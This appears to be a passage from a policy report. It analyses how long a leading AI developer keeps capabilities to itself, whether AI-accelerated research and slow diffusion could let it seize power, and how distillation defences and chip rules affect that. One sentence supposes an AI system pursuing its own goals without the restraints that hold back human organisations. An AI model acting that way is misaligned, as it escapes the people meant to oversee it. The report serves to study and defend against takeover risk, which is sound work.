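The gap is even wider for institutions that are slow to adopt what followers release. In this example, a court that installs each model a year after the follower publishes it is 16 months behind the leader. With progress at five times the ordinary rate, that lag equals 80 months of ordinary progress.

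More progress doesn't always bring more power. If two models can both find every serious flaw in a piece of software, the better one has no advantage in attacking it. But where attackers and defenders compete directly, as they do over most computer networks, a wider capability gap could make the leader's attack faster and harder to notice. That would shorten the time needed to seize power without changing how long the lead lasts.

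### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence on acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR's staff access to internal data and employees for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), the assessment's main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

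According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

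At 1.9 times the rate of progress two years earlier, a six-month lead gives Anthropic as much advantage as a lead of more than 11 months would have given it then.

Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". The company had a legitimate reason to keep its methods from rivals, but the redactions make it harder for outsiders to judge how large its lead is.

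The acceleration also looks smaller when METR includes models from every developer, at only 1.4 times the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic might be pulling away from its competitors, but that METR offered two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

Anthropic's own figures are more dramatic, but most measure activity rather than progress. *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In March, the median estimate among 130 research employees was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

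The largest gains are on tasks with a fixed goal. In one test, a model has to make the training code for a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Anthropic says its models are still much weaker at deciding which goals to pursue. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports a September estimate that the company's model was directing 26 percent of this work, which leaves humans in charge of almost three-quarters.

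In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why doubling overall progress takes much more than twice the research labour. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic study. Capability depends on both training compute and the efficiency of the algorithms. If AI speeds up only algorithmic progress, that progress must become more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

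Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of their product. With compute unchanged, doubling progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra puts the necessary increase at about tenfold by late 2026. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold increase, which is consistent with that estimate, but people are poor judges of how much they would have achieved without a tool.

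### Whether chips and experiments limit the speed-up

The calculation assumes that extra labour can partly make up for a shortage of experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how far it can. They model research effort *F* as a combination of compute *K* and labour *L*:

*F* = [γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

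The number γ is the weight of compute, and σ measures how easily labour can replace compute. If compute and labour have equal weight and AI provides ten times as much labour with the same compute, research effort rises 4.6-fold when σ is 2.58, Whitfill and Wu's main estimate, and 3.2-fold when σ is 1. It doesn't rise at all when σ is zero, because extra ideas then can't be tested without more chips.

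Whitfill and Wu's data came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages rose relative to the price of compute, and the companies bought much more compute per employee. This suggested that compute and labour replace each other easily. But a useful experiment gets more expensive as the leading models grow. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments near the scale of the latest models each company could afford, they estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, at −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the same data supported both sides of the dispute.

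Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. The data had only 27 observations, and the two economists had no figures on research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. If that is right, the assumption was far off for at least one of the four companies.

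Anthropic's recent acceleration is some evidence against a complete bottleneck. If extra labour were useless without extra experiments, AI assistance could not have doubled the rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR's report as finding no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But the conclusion that AI caused most of the doubling depends on redacted evidence, and a bottleneck could still appear later.

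Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the speed-up could sustain itself with no growth in chips or staff. Better models make research more productive, the research makes algorithms more efficient, and efficient algorithms produce better models. Let *x* be the proportional gain in research productivity from one extra ECI point, and let *r* be the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort. Using Epoch AI's figures, they estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. The acceleration sustains itself if

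6.5 × *r* × *x* > 1.

With *r* at about 1, each ECI point has to make research at least 15% more productive for acceleration to sustain itself. Their rough estimate since coding agents arrived is 9%, so each extra point eventually leads to about 0.6 of another and the effect dies away. They add that the return has been rising and that their model doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. This is compatible with METR's finding, since Anthropic's chips and staff were growing too.

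Even a 9% return per ECI point would help a leader that keeps its best model to itself. In May, open-weight models averaged 8 ECI points behind the best closed ones. At that return, an 8-point lead makes research almost exactly twice as productive, so a follower limited to its own models would do half as much research with the same people and chips. Most followers can reduce that disadvantage by renting the leader's public model, but they can't rent one the leader hasn't released.

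*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* considers a different limit, the tasks that only humans can do. Its model separates running AI more cheaply from enabling it to do more kinds of research task. When research needs every kind of task and people still have to do some of them, extra copies of an AI help less and less. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it can't show whether those would stop an acceleration.

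A compute bottleneck would only partly ease concerns about concentration. It would slow the leader and keep the capability gap from growing so quickly, but it might also make the lead last longer. The leader usually has more chips than its followers, and if experiments are the bottleneck in research, a follower with a tenth of the chips can't make up the difference with clever AI researchers.

Anthropic's Amodei wrote in 2025 that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help build better AI. That advantage is over other developers, and whether it also brings power over a country depends on what happens outside the laboratory.

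### Why conversion might be slow

Research can speed up without everything else doing the same. Let *a* be the months of planning, programming and analysis a seizure would need at human speed, *s* the factor by which AI speeds up that work, and *b* the months of other work that AI can't hurry. Then

conversion time = *a*/*s* + *b*.

Suppose seizing power requires 12 months of work that AI can speed up fivefold and six months of work that it can't speed up. The total is then 8.4 months, and even infinitely fast AI could not reduce it below six. Extra capability therefore helps most with plans that consist almost entirely of digital work, and much less with plans that need new machines.

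Building an army of robots would require factories, metals, batteries and time for testing. Better designs might speed this up, but a leader that started from nothing would probably need years. Taking control of systems that a country already uses would be much quicker, so the time needed to seize power depends heavily on how much of the country's army and administration already runs on AI.

Institutions can also resist. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and General Walther von Lüttwitz seized Berlin in a morning and drove out the German government. Civil servants refused to cooperate, a general strike shut down the city, and the new regime gave up after four days. Kapp's conversion time was short if we measure only until his troops occupied the ministries, but by the definition used here he never converted his advantage.

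AI could weaken that kind of resistance by doing the strikers' work. A ministry could keep paying pensions and collecting taxes without most of its officials if it had already installed and tested the AI systems. But a newly trained model cannot run a port or a power station if people still have to operate the equipment. This obstacle will shrink as automation spreads, regardless of how the lag between developers changes.

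Foreign rivals might try to stop the leading project before they catch up with it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that no great power would stand by while another gained a monopoly on superintelligence. A rival could spy on the project, sabotage its training runs with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

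If they are right, the original test is too simple. A rival with no comparable model can still stop the leader, so a conversion time shorter than the exclusive window doesn't guarantee success. The leader would also have to finish before rivals noticed the attempt and responded.

Their deterrent works only if rivals can see each other's progress, which is difficult when companies use strong models for weeks before announcing them. A government may not know that a rival has crossed a dangerous threshold, or may hesitate to bomb a data centre because of a rumour. It could also attack a project that posed no threat because it feared being too late. And a foreign power has less reason to intervene when a faction uses AI to take over its own country and does not threaten the neighbours.

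Nuclear weapons are a stronger barrier to domination abroad. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and national security, doubt that AI would make a disarming first strike safe, according to Luisa Rodriguez's summary of an interview with them. The attacker could never rehearse against the real target, so it could not be nearly certain of success. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. A strike that destroyed 95% of a state's 300 warheads would leave 15, enough to destroy several of the attacker's cities.

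They think that a cyberattack on the networks connecting leaders to their weapons is the most plausible way around this problem, though a very uncertain one. So a few months' lead is unlikely to be enough to disarm another nuclear power. But nuclear deterrence doesn't protect citizens whose own government has the lead, since no one would threaten nuclear war on their behalf.

A leader could also entrench itself gradually through money, compute and contracts instead of seizing power suddenly. RAND has modelled how economic feedback could turn a temporary lead into a lasting constraint on a rival country.

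### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for just over four years, from its first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. That is about six times the longest window estimated for Anthropic. The monopoly did not give the United States lasting dominance, or even make the Soviet Union back down in central Europe. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin for almost a year.

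One reason is that the United States had very few atomic bombs. David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) lists two in the stockpile at the end of 1945, nine in July 1946, 13 in July 1947 and 50 in July 1948. None of them was assembled, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. In 1948 the air force had only about 30 bombers able to carry them.

Even a much larger attack might not have turned the American lead into victory. In May 1949, almost four years after the first atomic test, a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to hit 70 Soviet cities with atomic bombs. The committee expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but not to force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe.

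American leaders also chose not to use their nuclear monopoly to seize power. Some prominent people, including the mathematician John von Neumann, favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could arm itself, but the government rejected preventive war. The monopoly is therefore weak evidence about what a more ruthless leader could have done. Bostrom lists reasons why human organisations hold back from using a decisive advantage, such as aversion to risk and trouble coordinating, but these might not apply to an AI system pursuing its own goals.

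The United States also misjudged how long its lead would last. Shortly before the Soviet test, American intelligence estimated that it would most likely happen in mid-1953. A government that had planned around that estimate would have lost its monopoly almost four years earlier than expected, partly because Soviet spies had obtained the design. AI developers face the same uncertainty, which should discourage a cautious leader from staking everything on a lead of unknown length but could also encourage a reckless one to act immediately.

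The atomic bomb is a poor guide to AI for several reasons. Making a second bomb took scarce uranium or plutonium, whereas a company with enough chips can run thousands of copies of a new model as soon as its training ends. The first bombs did not speed up research into better ones, as AI models might. Above all, an atomic bomb is almost useless for taking over one's own country. Its owner can't use it to read officials' messages, replace disobedient soldiers or run a ministry, and can't set it off in secret.

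The threat of nuclear retaliation makes domination harder today than in 1945, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. An AI leader that threatened the world would face several nuclear-armed states. The US nuclear monopoly is thus reassuring evidence about short leads between great powers, but it provides very little evidence about coups.

If AI made the leader advance eight times as fast, a six-month lead would yield as much technical progress as those four years. But the leader would still have only six months to install equipment, win over officials or survive a strike. Faster research reduces *a*/*s* in the formula above, but most of what held the Americans back belongs in *b*.

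### When three, six or twelve months would be enough

The window would be three months only if a follower moved as quickly as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro and the leader released its model within weeks. The working estimate for the release lag alone is six months. A twelve-month window is plausible if a leader keeps a model private for half a year, or if followers lose access to the outputs they distil. The recent estimate is seven to eight months.

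The conversion times below are invented to show how the test works. In the first five rows, the planning and programming would take six months at human speed, and there is at least one further month that AI can't shorten. The assumption about deployment changes the answer most. A three-month lead could be enough if the army and ministries already use the leader's systems, but even a six-month lead is too short if they first have to install a new model, which takes eight months here.

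| Assumptions | Conversion time | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army and ministries already run on the leader's AI, which speeds up digital work fivefold | 2.2 months | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| The same, but strikes and disobedience add three months | 5.2 months | Too short | Enough | Enough |
| Army and ministries already run on the leader's AI, but it doesn't speed up the work | 7 months | Too short | Too short | Enough |
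| Fivefold speed-up, but army and ministries need eight months to install the new model | 10.2 months | Too short | Too short | Enough |
| Fivefold speed-up, but the leader needs two years to build its own robots and weapons | 26.2 months | Too short | Too short | Too short |
| The leader wants world domination, and a rival can still retaliate with nuclear weapons | No time limit would make it safe | Too short | Too short | Too short |
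| A head of state already commands obedient AI forces and needs no exclusive ability | The window doesn't matter | Enough | Enough | Enough |

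## Tracking what laboratories and governments do to slow copying

In 2026 American AI companies and the US government tried to slow copying. If they succeed, the time that leaders have a capability to themselves could grow from the recent seven or eight months to a year, which would be long enough for some seizures of power that a shorter lead rules out. The delay would also give defenders more time to prepare before anyone can download a dangerous model.

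### From the April memorandum to the July accusation

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mostly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists four government commitments: to tell AI companies who was distilling their models and how, to help them coordinate, to develop best practices with them, and to explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. None of these commitments restricted anyone, and according to a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle (2026), distillation is not in itself illegal.

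A bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would go further. House members introduced it on 15 April, according to The Next Web, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) explains that officials would have 180 days to identify the companies responsible and would then publish their names. The Commerce Department would decide whether to add those companies to its Entity List, which stops American firms from supplying them with controlled goods without a licence. The president could also choose to freeze their assets. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* defends that discretion because it lets the government offer not to freeze a company's assets if the company stops distilling.

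The bill's supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. On 15 November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, an accusation the evidence supports only weakly. He also defended distillation that produces smaller, more efficient models, saying it played "a vital role" in open innovation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* interprets this as distinguishing ordinary or authorised distillation from large covert campaigns that use fraudulent accounts. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for such covert campaigns.

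This distinction would let the government punish a company for how it trained a model without restricting the open weights that many American firms use. But it is hard to apply, because a model's weights don't reveal where its training text came from. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by 15 October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. Z.ai was already on the list for other reasons when it released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so a listing alone doesn't stop a developer from catching up.

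### Anthropic's defences

Anthropic did more than the government to directly hinder distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers collected from Claude by 90% to 99%.

Distillers mainly want the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports that Anthropic trained student models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained with the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a public software test, while one trained with only summaries of it scored 71.8%.

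Anthropic therefore restricted access to the reasoning of its newer models. It also built classifiers that detect attempts to extract reasoning and wrongly block fewer than one request in 1,000. Anthropic lowers usage limits for accounts that keep trying, has charged since 24 September for requests that its most accurate safeguards block, and has banned tens of thousands of accounts.

These defences required some developers to update their software, and a few legitimate users now pay for requests that Anthropic blocks by mistake. Anthropic says it also gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, whose traffic totalled trillions of tokens. The lost revenue makes it less likely that the policy is only for show, but a company might accept that loss either to prevent misuse or to protect its lead.

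Anthropic had attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. If the cut applied evenly to exchanges, Moonshot could still collect about 2.3 million in three months after a 90% cut, but only about 230,000 after a 99% cut. DeepSeek trained the models it distilled from R1 on about 800,000 samples, so only the 90% cut would leave enough text for similar training.

The cut also applies only to Claude, and Anthropic warned that distillers could move to models with weaker protection. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, cites a Reuters report that Moonshot switched to Google and Meta models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. In July, Nathan Lambert had ranked Moonshot's best public model above Google's and Meta's, so their models may be less useful to distill from, although Meta at least has released stronger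 ones since.

### The November rule on overseas computing

Chinese developers also need chips to do their own research and to train on whatever they copy. American export controls limit the chips they can import, but they could still rent Nvidia chips in other countries. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report in The Information that such chips were crucial to developing Kimi K3.

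On 15 November the Commerce Department released a rule intended to keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November.

According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced American chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies if the computing power is for those companies' foreign subsidiaries.

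Computing power is significant if it exceeds 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 16,000. The limit is therefore

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 chips.

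KIberblick gives the same figure, or about 330 of the newer B200 chips.

A cluster of 750 H100s is useful for research but small for training a leading model. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations per second, the cluster would take about five months to perform the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-R1. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, and training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. If Moonshot trained K3 on 30 trillion tokens (an assumed figure), the same cluster would take about two years to train it.

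The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, whoever the final customer is, because officials fear the chips will end up in China. Qualifying companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. A Malaysian cloud company may therefore need a licence for chips that an American competitor can install in the same country without one. This favours American companies, five of which already own most of the world's AI computing power.

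Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The department is accepting comments until 19 January, so the terms could still change. The rule also formally removes an earlier control on exporting model weights, but the government had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

Anti-distillation safeguards and chip controls reinforce each other. Suppose distillation makes a follower's chips four times as productive, and renting chips overseas doubles the number it can use. Losing distillation would cut its effective compute to a quarter, losing the rented chips would cut it to a half, and losing both would cut it to an eighth. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a policy memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called on the government to address this link, which the April memorandum had left out.

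### What has slowed so far

The first evidence that these measures are affecting release dates comes from a Reuters report of 26 November, carried by the Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). According to anonymous people familiar with the companies, Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had fallen behind schedule, and Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

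The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

| Reported effect | Status by early December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Distillers get 90–99% less data from Claude | Has happened | Anthropic's own early figures |
| Moonshot distils Google and Meta models instead | Has reportedly happened | Reuters, cited by Constantin |
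| GLM-5.5 misses its planned November release | Has happened | Two anonymous people (The Business Times) |
| Cloud business worth $12.58 billion delayed or cancelled | Has happened | SemiAnalysis, cited by AIAIAI.FYI |
| GLM-5.5 slips to the first quarter of 2027 or later | Possible | One anonymous person (The Business Times) |
| Moonshot takes 12 months or more between major releases | Expected only if it loses all overseas computing | Anonymous people (The Business Times) |
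| Kimi K4 arrives in mid-2027 | Depends on the same condition | KIberblick |

The new chip rule can't have caused much of GLM-5.5's delay up to that point, because it took effect only a week before the report and existing data centres have until February to comply. One person attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, which fits the timing of Anthropic's changes. But large training runs are often late for ordinary reasons, and someone close to a company might prefer to blame American obstruction. One late model is weak evidence that the safeguards have slowed Chinese development in general.

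Z.ai has also continued to release models. On 23 November it published GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company designed its delayed flagship, GLM-5.5, to have about 3 trillion. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match other models with 2 or 3 trillion parameters. If independent tests confirm this, GLM-5.5 will matter less than its size suggests.

It is also uncertain how much overseas computing Chinese companies will lose. SemiAnalysis suggests that they may train models at home and use foreign data centres to serve customers, and the government could grant some licences. The Business Times reports that data-centre operators elsewhere in Asia are already looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. If those clients include the leading AI companies, the rule will transfer computing power from followers to leaders.

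### Beijing and open release

China's government could slow diffusion more quickly than Washington could, by stopping Chinese companies from publishing weights. In a joint report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) writes that Beijing has "reportedly considered" restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. Considering restrictions falls well short of imposing a ban, and Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

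Chinese policy has so far favoured openness. The State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and Xi Jinping publicly backed open source in July. The two American committees see this as a strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. If they are right, Beijing has more reason to keep weights open while it is winning users than afterwards.

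The companies have begun to tighten their licence terms. The committees found that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. This limits big firms' access to the models, but it doesn't stop a university or a newspaper from downloading them.

### The case for slowing copying

Nobody can withdraw a dangerous open model after its release, and the committees report that removing a model's safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars in computing. A closed model's developer can still block a user or repair a faulty filter. If there is serious doubt about whether a capability is safe to publish, waiting keeps both options available.

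In late September and early October, attackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the committees cite, they used a Chinese-made security tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The breaches show that criminals can use an open model, but the attackers might have succeeded without it.

Delay is most valuable if defenders use it. Suppose a company gives defenders a model that finds serious flaws in software, and they fix half of the remaining flaws every two months. A criminal who got the same model six months later could try only an eighth of the flaws that were available on the first day.

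The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, warns that Chinese developers secure the gains from each American model they distil, just as AI is about to speed up AI research. On this view, a model copied now is worth more than one copied earlier, because it could help China's security services build the next generation themselves.

### The case against slowing it

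CNAS's forecast can also support the opposite conclusion. If AI is about to speed up AI research, a leader that nobody can copy will pull ahead faster than past leaders did. People who mainly fear the Chinese state will see that lead as protection, but those who mainly fear the leading company or its government will see the loss of rivals that might have restrained it.

Even a few extra months of delay could make a power grab feasible. In the invented scenarios discussed earlier, two plans to seize power were too slow for a six-month lead but fitted within a twelve-month one. Each extra month also helps defenders less than the one before. If they fix half the remaining flaws every two months, they remove 87.5% of the flaws in the first six months and only another 11% in the next six. Defenders may therefore get much of the benefit before the added risk of a power grab becomes serious.

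This reasoning applies best to software, although better models keep finding new flaws there. Nobody can patch human bodies against a new pathogen the way they patch a browser, so a longer delay may be justified for help with biological weapons. The same reasoning is weaker support for slowing the spread of general abilities such as programming and analysis, which courts and opposition parties could use to defend themselves.

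Government policy may also be shortening the time needed to seize power. In June President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the military and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that the memorandum also orders them to protect American models from distillation, and bars suppliers from disabling, without the government's approval, a system that the armed forces depend on. Slow adoption was one of the main obstacles to converting a lead into power. Speeding it up weakens that obstacle, while the measures against copying lengthen the lead.

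The ban on disabling systems makes it harder for a company to blackmail the armed forces, but it also stops the company from cutting off a government that uses the AI against its own citizens.

The people who decide how much to slow copying also stand to gain from a longer lead. Anthropic supports export controls to help maintain America's lead. On 16 July, the day Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic was urging tighter controls. Anthropic may sincerely believe that this makes the world safer, but a leader that wanted power for itself could use the same arguments and safeguards.

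An analysis from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai describes the campaign against distillation as a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about Chinese open models. A Chinese university is hardly neutral in this dispute, but the Trump administration has itself argued for open models. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) said that start-ups could use them "without being dependent on a closed model provider". Such dependence would be a greater problem for a court or an election authority than for a start-up.

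### Proposals that might serve both aims

Wider supervised access is the most direct attempt to serve both aims. A developer keeps the weights private but lets more outsiders use the model under agreed conditions. Anthropic does this through Project Glasswing, which gives selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, and has announced that it is adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. These defenders can use the capability months before criminals can download an equivalent.

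Project Glasswing does less to prevent concentration because Anthropic chooses the members, limits what they may do and can remove them. It would be a stronger check if members included bodies with a duty to restrain companies and governments, such as courts, legislative committees and foreign regulators, and if Anthropic could not exclude them on its own. The June memorandum already gives the American military a guarantee of this kind. An independent inspector would need one at least as much, because the company or government it inspected would have a motive to cut off its access.

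Companies could also share information about distillers without coordinating their businesses more broadly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already share some through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but Just Security reports that uncertainty about antitrust law holds them back. Its contributor wants regulators to confirm that companies may share narrow security information, such as the signs of a fraudulent account network, as regulators did for cybersecurity in 2014. Keeping the information narrow matters for concentration because cooperation against copying could become a cartel if leading companies also discussed prices, release dates or which customers to refuse.

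The two House committees recommend building American open-weight models that can compete with Chinese ones on price and performance. That would keep advanced AI publicly available even if Chinese companies fell behind or stopped publishing their models. But criminals could download an American model too, so the plan would limit misuse only if the developer left out or weakened the most dangerous abilities. The plan would also put the makers of the best closed and open models under the authority of one government.

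The distillation bill would require an official assessment of how much each accused company's models depend on distillation, with annual updates for three years. Just Security notes that the public evidence doesn't yet show how much any particular developer's models do. Congress could use the assessments to estimate how many months a safeguard adds to the leading developers' head start before deciding whether it is worth having.

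## Recognising that diffusion is slowing

The export rule of November 2026 and the new defences against distillation could take months to show up in the measured lag, because analysts can measure it only when a follower releases a model. A slowdown should appear sooner in chip supplies and release schedules, but changes there are easier to misread. The table lists eight signals, roughly from earliest to latest warning. The thresholds are rules of thumb that nobody has tested on a real slowdown.

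| Signal | What to record | Change that would count | How early it warns | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ratio | The leader's compute for research and training, divided by the best follower's | The ratio doubles | Six months to a year ahead | The leader buys chips mainly to serve customers |
| Postponed releases | Planned and actual release dates | Two followers each run more than three months late | A few months ahead | A short safety review or an ordinary delay |
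| Closed weights | Whether each follower publishes its best model, and how long after launch | The best open developer keeps a flagship closed | When the developer announces it | The weights follow a few weeks later |
| Independent followers | Developers with an open model less than six months behind | Only one remains | Before the lag rises | A developer is between releases |
| Public and held-out results | The follower's distance from the leader on each kind of test | The difference grows for two models in a row on the same tests | When outsiders test a new model | The tests changed, or have few questions |
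| Time unreleased | The dates on which staff and the public first get each leading model | A leader holds two flagships in a row for more than four months | Late, because companies publish the dates afterwards | One model needed unusual safeguards |
| Peak running lag | The running lag just before a better open model appears | It passes 200 days | During the slowdown | A better model is only weeks away |
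| Release lag | The lag of each open model that sets a new record | Four in a row, each longer than the last | Nine to 18 months after the slowdown begins | The index or its matching rule changed |

### The running lag after Kimi K3.1 Pro

By Raschka's count, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro started 64 days behind on 4 November. When someone publishes a better open-weight model, the running lag will have peaked at

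peak running lag = release lag of the current best open model + days until a better one appears.

If the next model takes six months, the peak will be 64 + 182 = 246 days. If it takes twelve months, the peak will be 64 + 365 = 429 days. If the new model again starts 64 days behind, the running lag drops back to 64 days in both cases, and an analyst who recorded only release lags would see no slowdown.

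Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026) reports that Kimi K4 may be delayed until mid-2027. If it is, and nobody else publishes a better open model first, the running lag will peak at about 300 days.

A peak of 246 days would be high, but not far above the last one. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in late July, and K3.1 Pro followed about 100 days later, so the running lag reached about 195 days in early November, unless another open model overtook K3 in between. At the present rate, the lag will pass that earlier peak in mid-March 2027. Until then, a rising lag is to be expected between releases.

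Six months may also be too long to assume between releases. Moonshot released K2, K2.5 and K3 six months apart, but it also published smaller upgrades. From K2 Thinking in November 2025 to K3.1 Pro a year later, it released five models at intervals of 82 to 100 days. If the next upgrade took another 100 days, it would arrive in mid-February 2027, and the running lag would peak at only 164 days. If Moonshot has published nothing better by the end of February, it will be behind its recent schedule a couple of weeks before the running lag passes its previous peak.

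### Releases by other developers

Other developers can reduce the lag while Moonshot is working on its next model. The figures below assume that every new model beats the best open model and starts 64 days behind.

| Each developer releases every | One developer | Two, evenly spaced | Three, evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 246 days | 155 days | 125 days |
| 12 months | 429 days | 247 days | 186 days |

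Two developers that each release once a year therefore keep the peak about as low as one that releases every six months, but only if their releases are spread out. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) notes that the three leading open models of April 2026, from Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek, all came out in the same week. If three developers released together once a year, the peak would still be 429 days.

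A weaker developer's release reduces the lag only when a stronger developer takes a long time to release its next model. Amazon released Ergo 27 days after K3.1 Pro, when the running lag was 91 days. Ergo was 175 days behind, so it did not reduce the lag. If Moonshot took a year to release its next model, the running lag would reach 246 days at the halfway point and 429 days just before the release. If Amazon published another model 175 days behind at the halfway point, the lag would drop to 175 days and then climb to 358 days before Moonshot's release.

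### How many releases make a trend

Few releases provide a new measurement. By June 2026, only 23 of the 324 open models in *How far behind is open-source AI?* had beaten every open model before them.

Raschka gives release lags of 71, 130, 95 and 64 days for four flagship models other than Ergo, from Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to K3.1 Pro. The average is 90 days and the standard deviation is about 30, so a lag of 120 days for the next model would be unremarkable. With so little data, a single model would have to be about 200 days behind to stand out. The range is wider for Chinese models, which Epoch AI found were between four and 14 months behind at different times since 2023.

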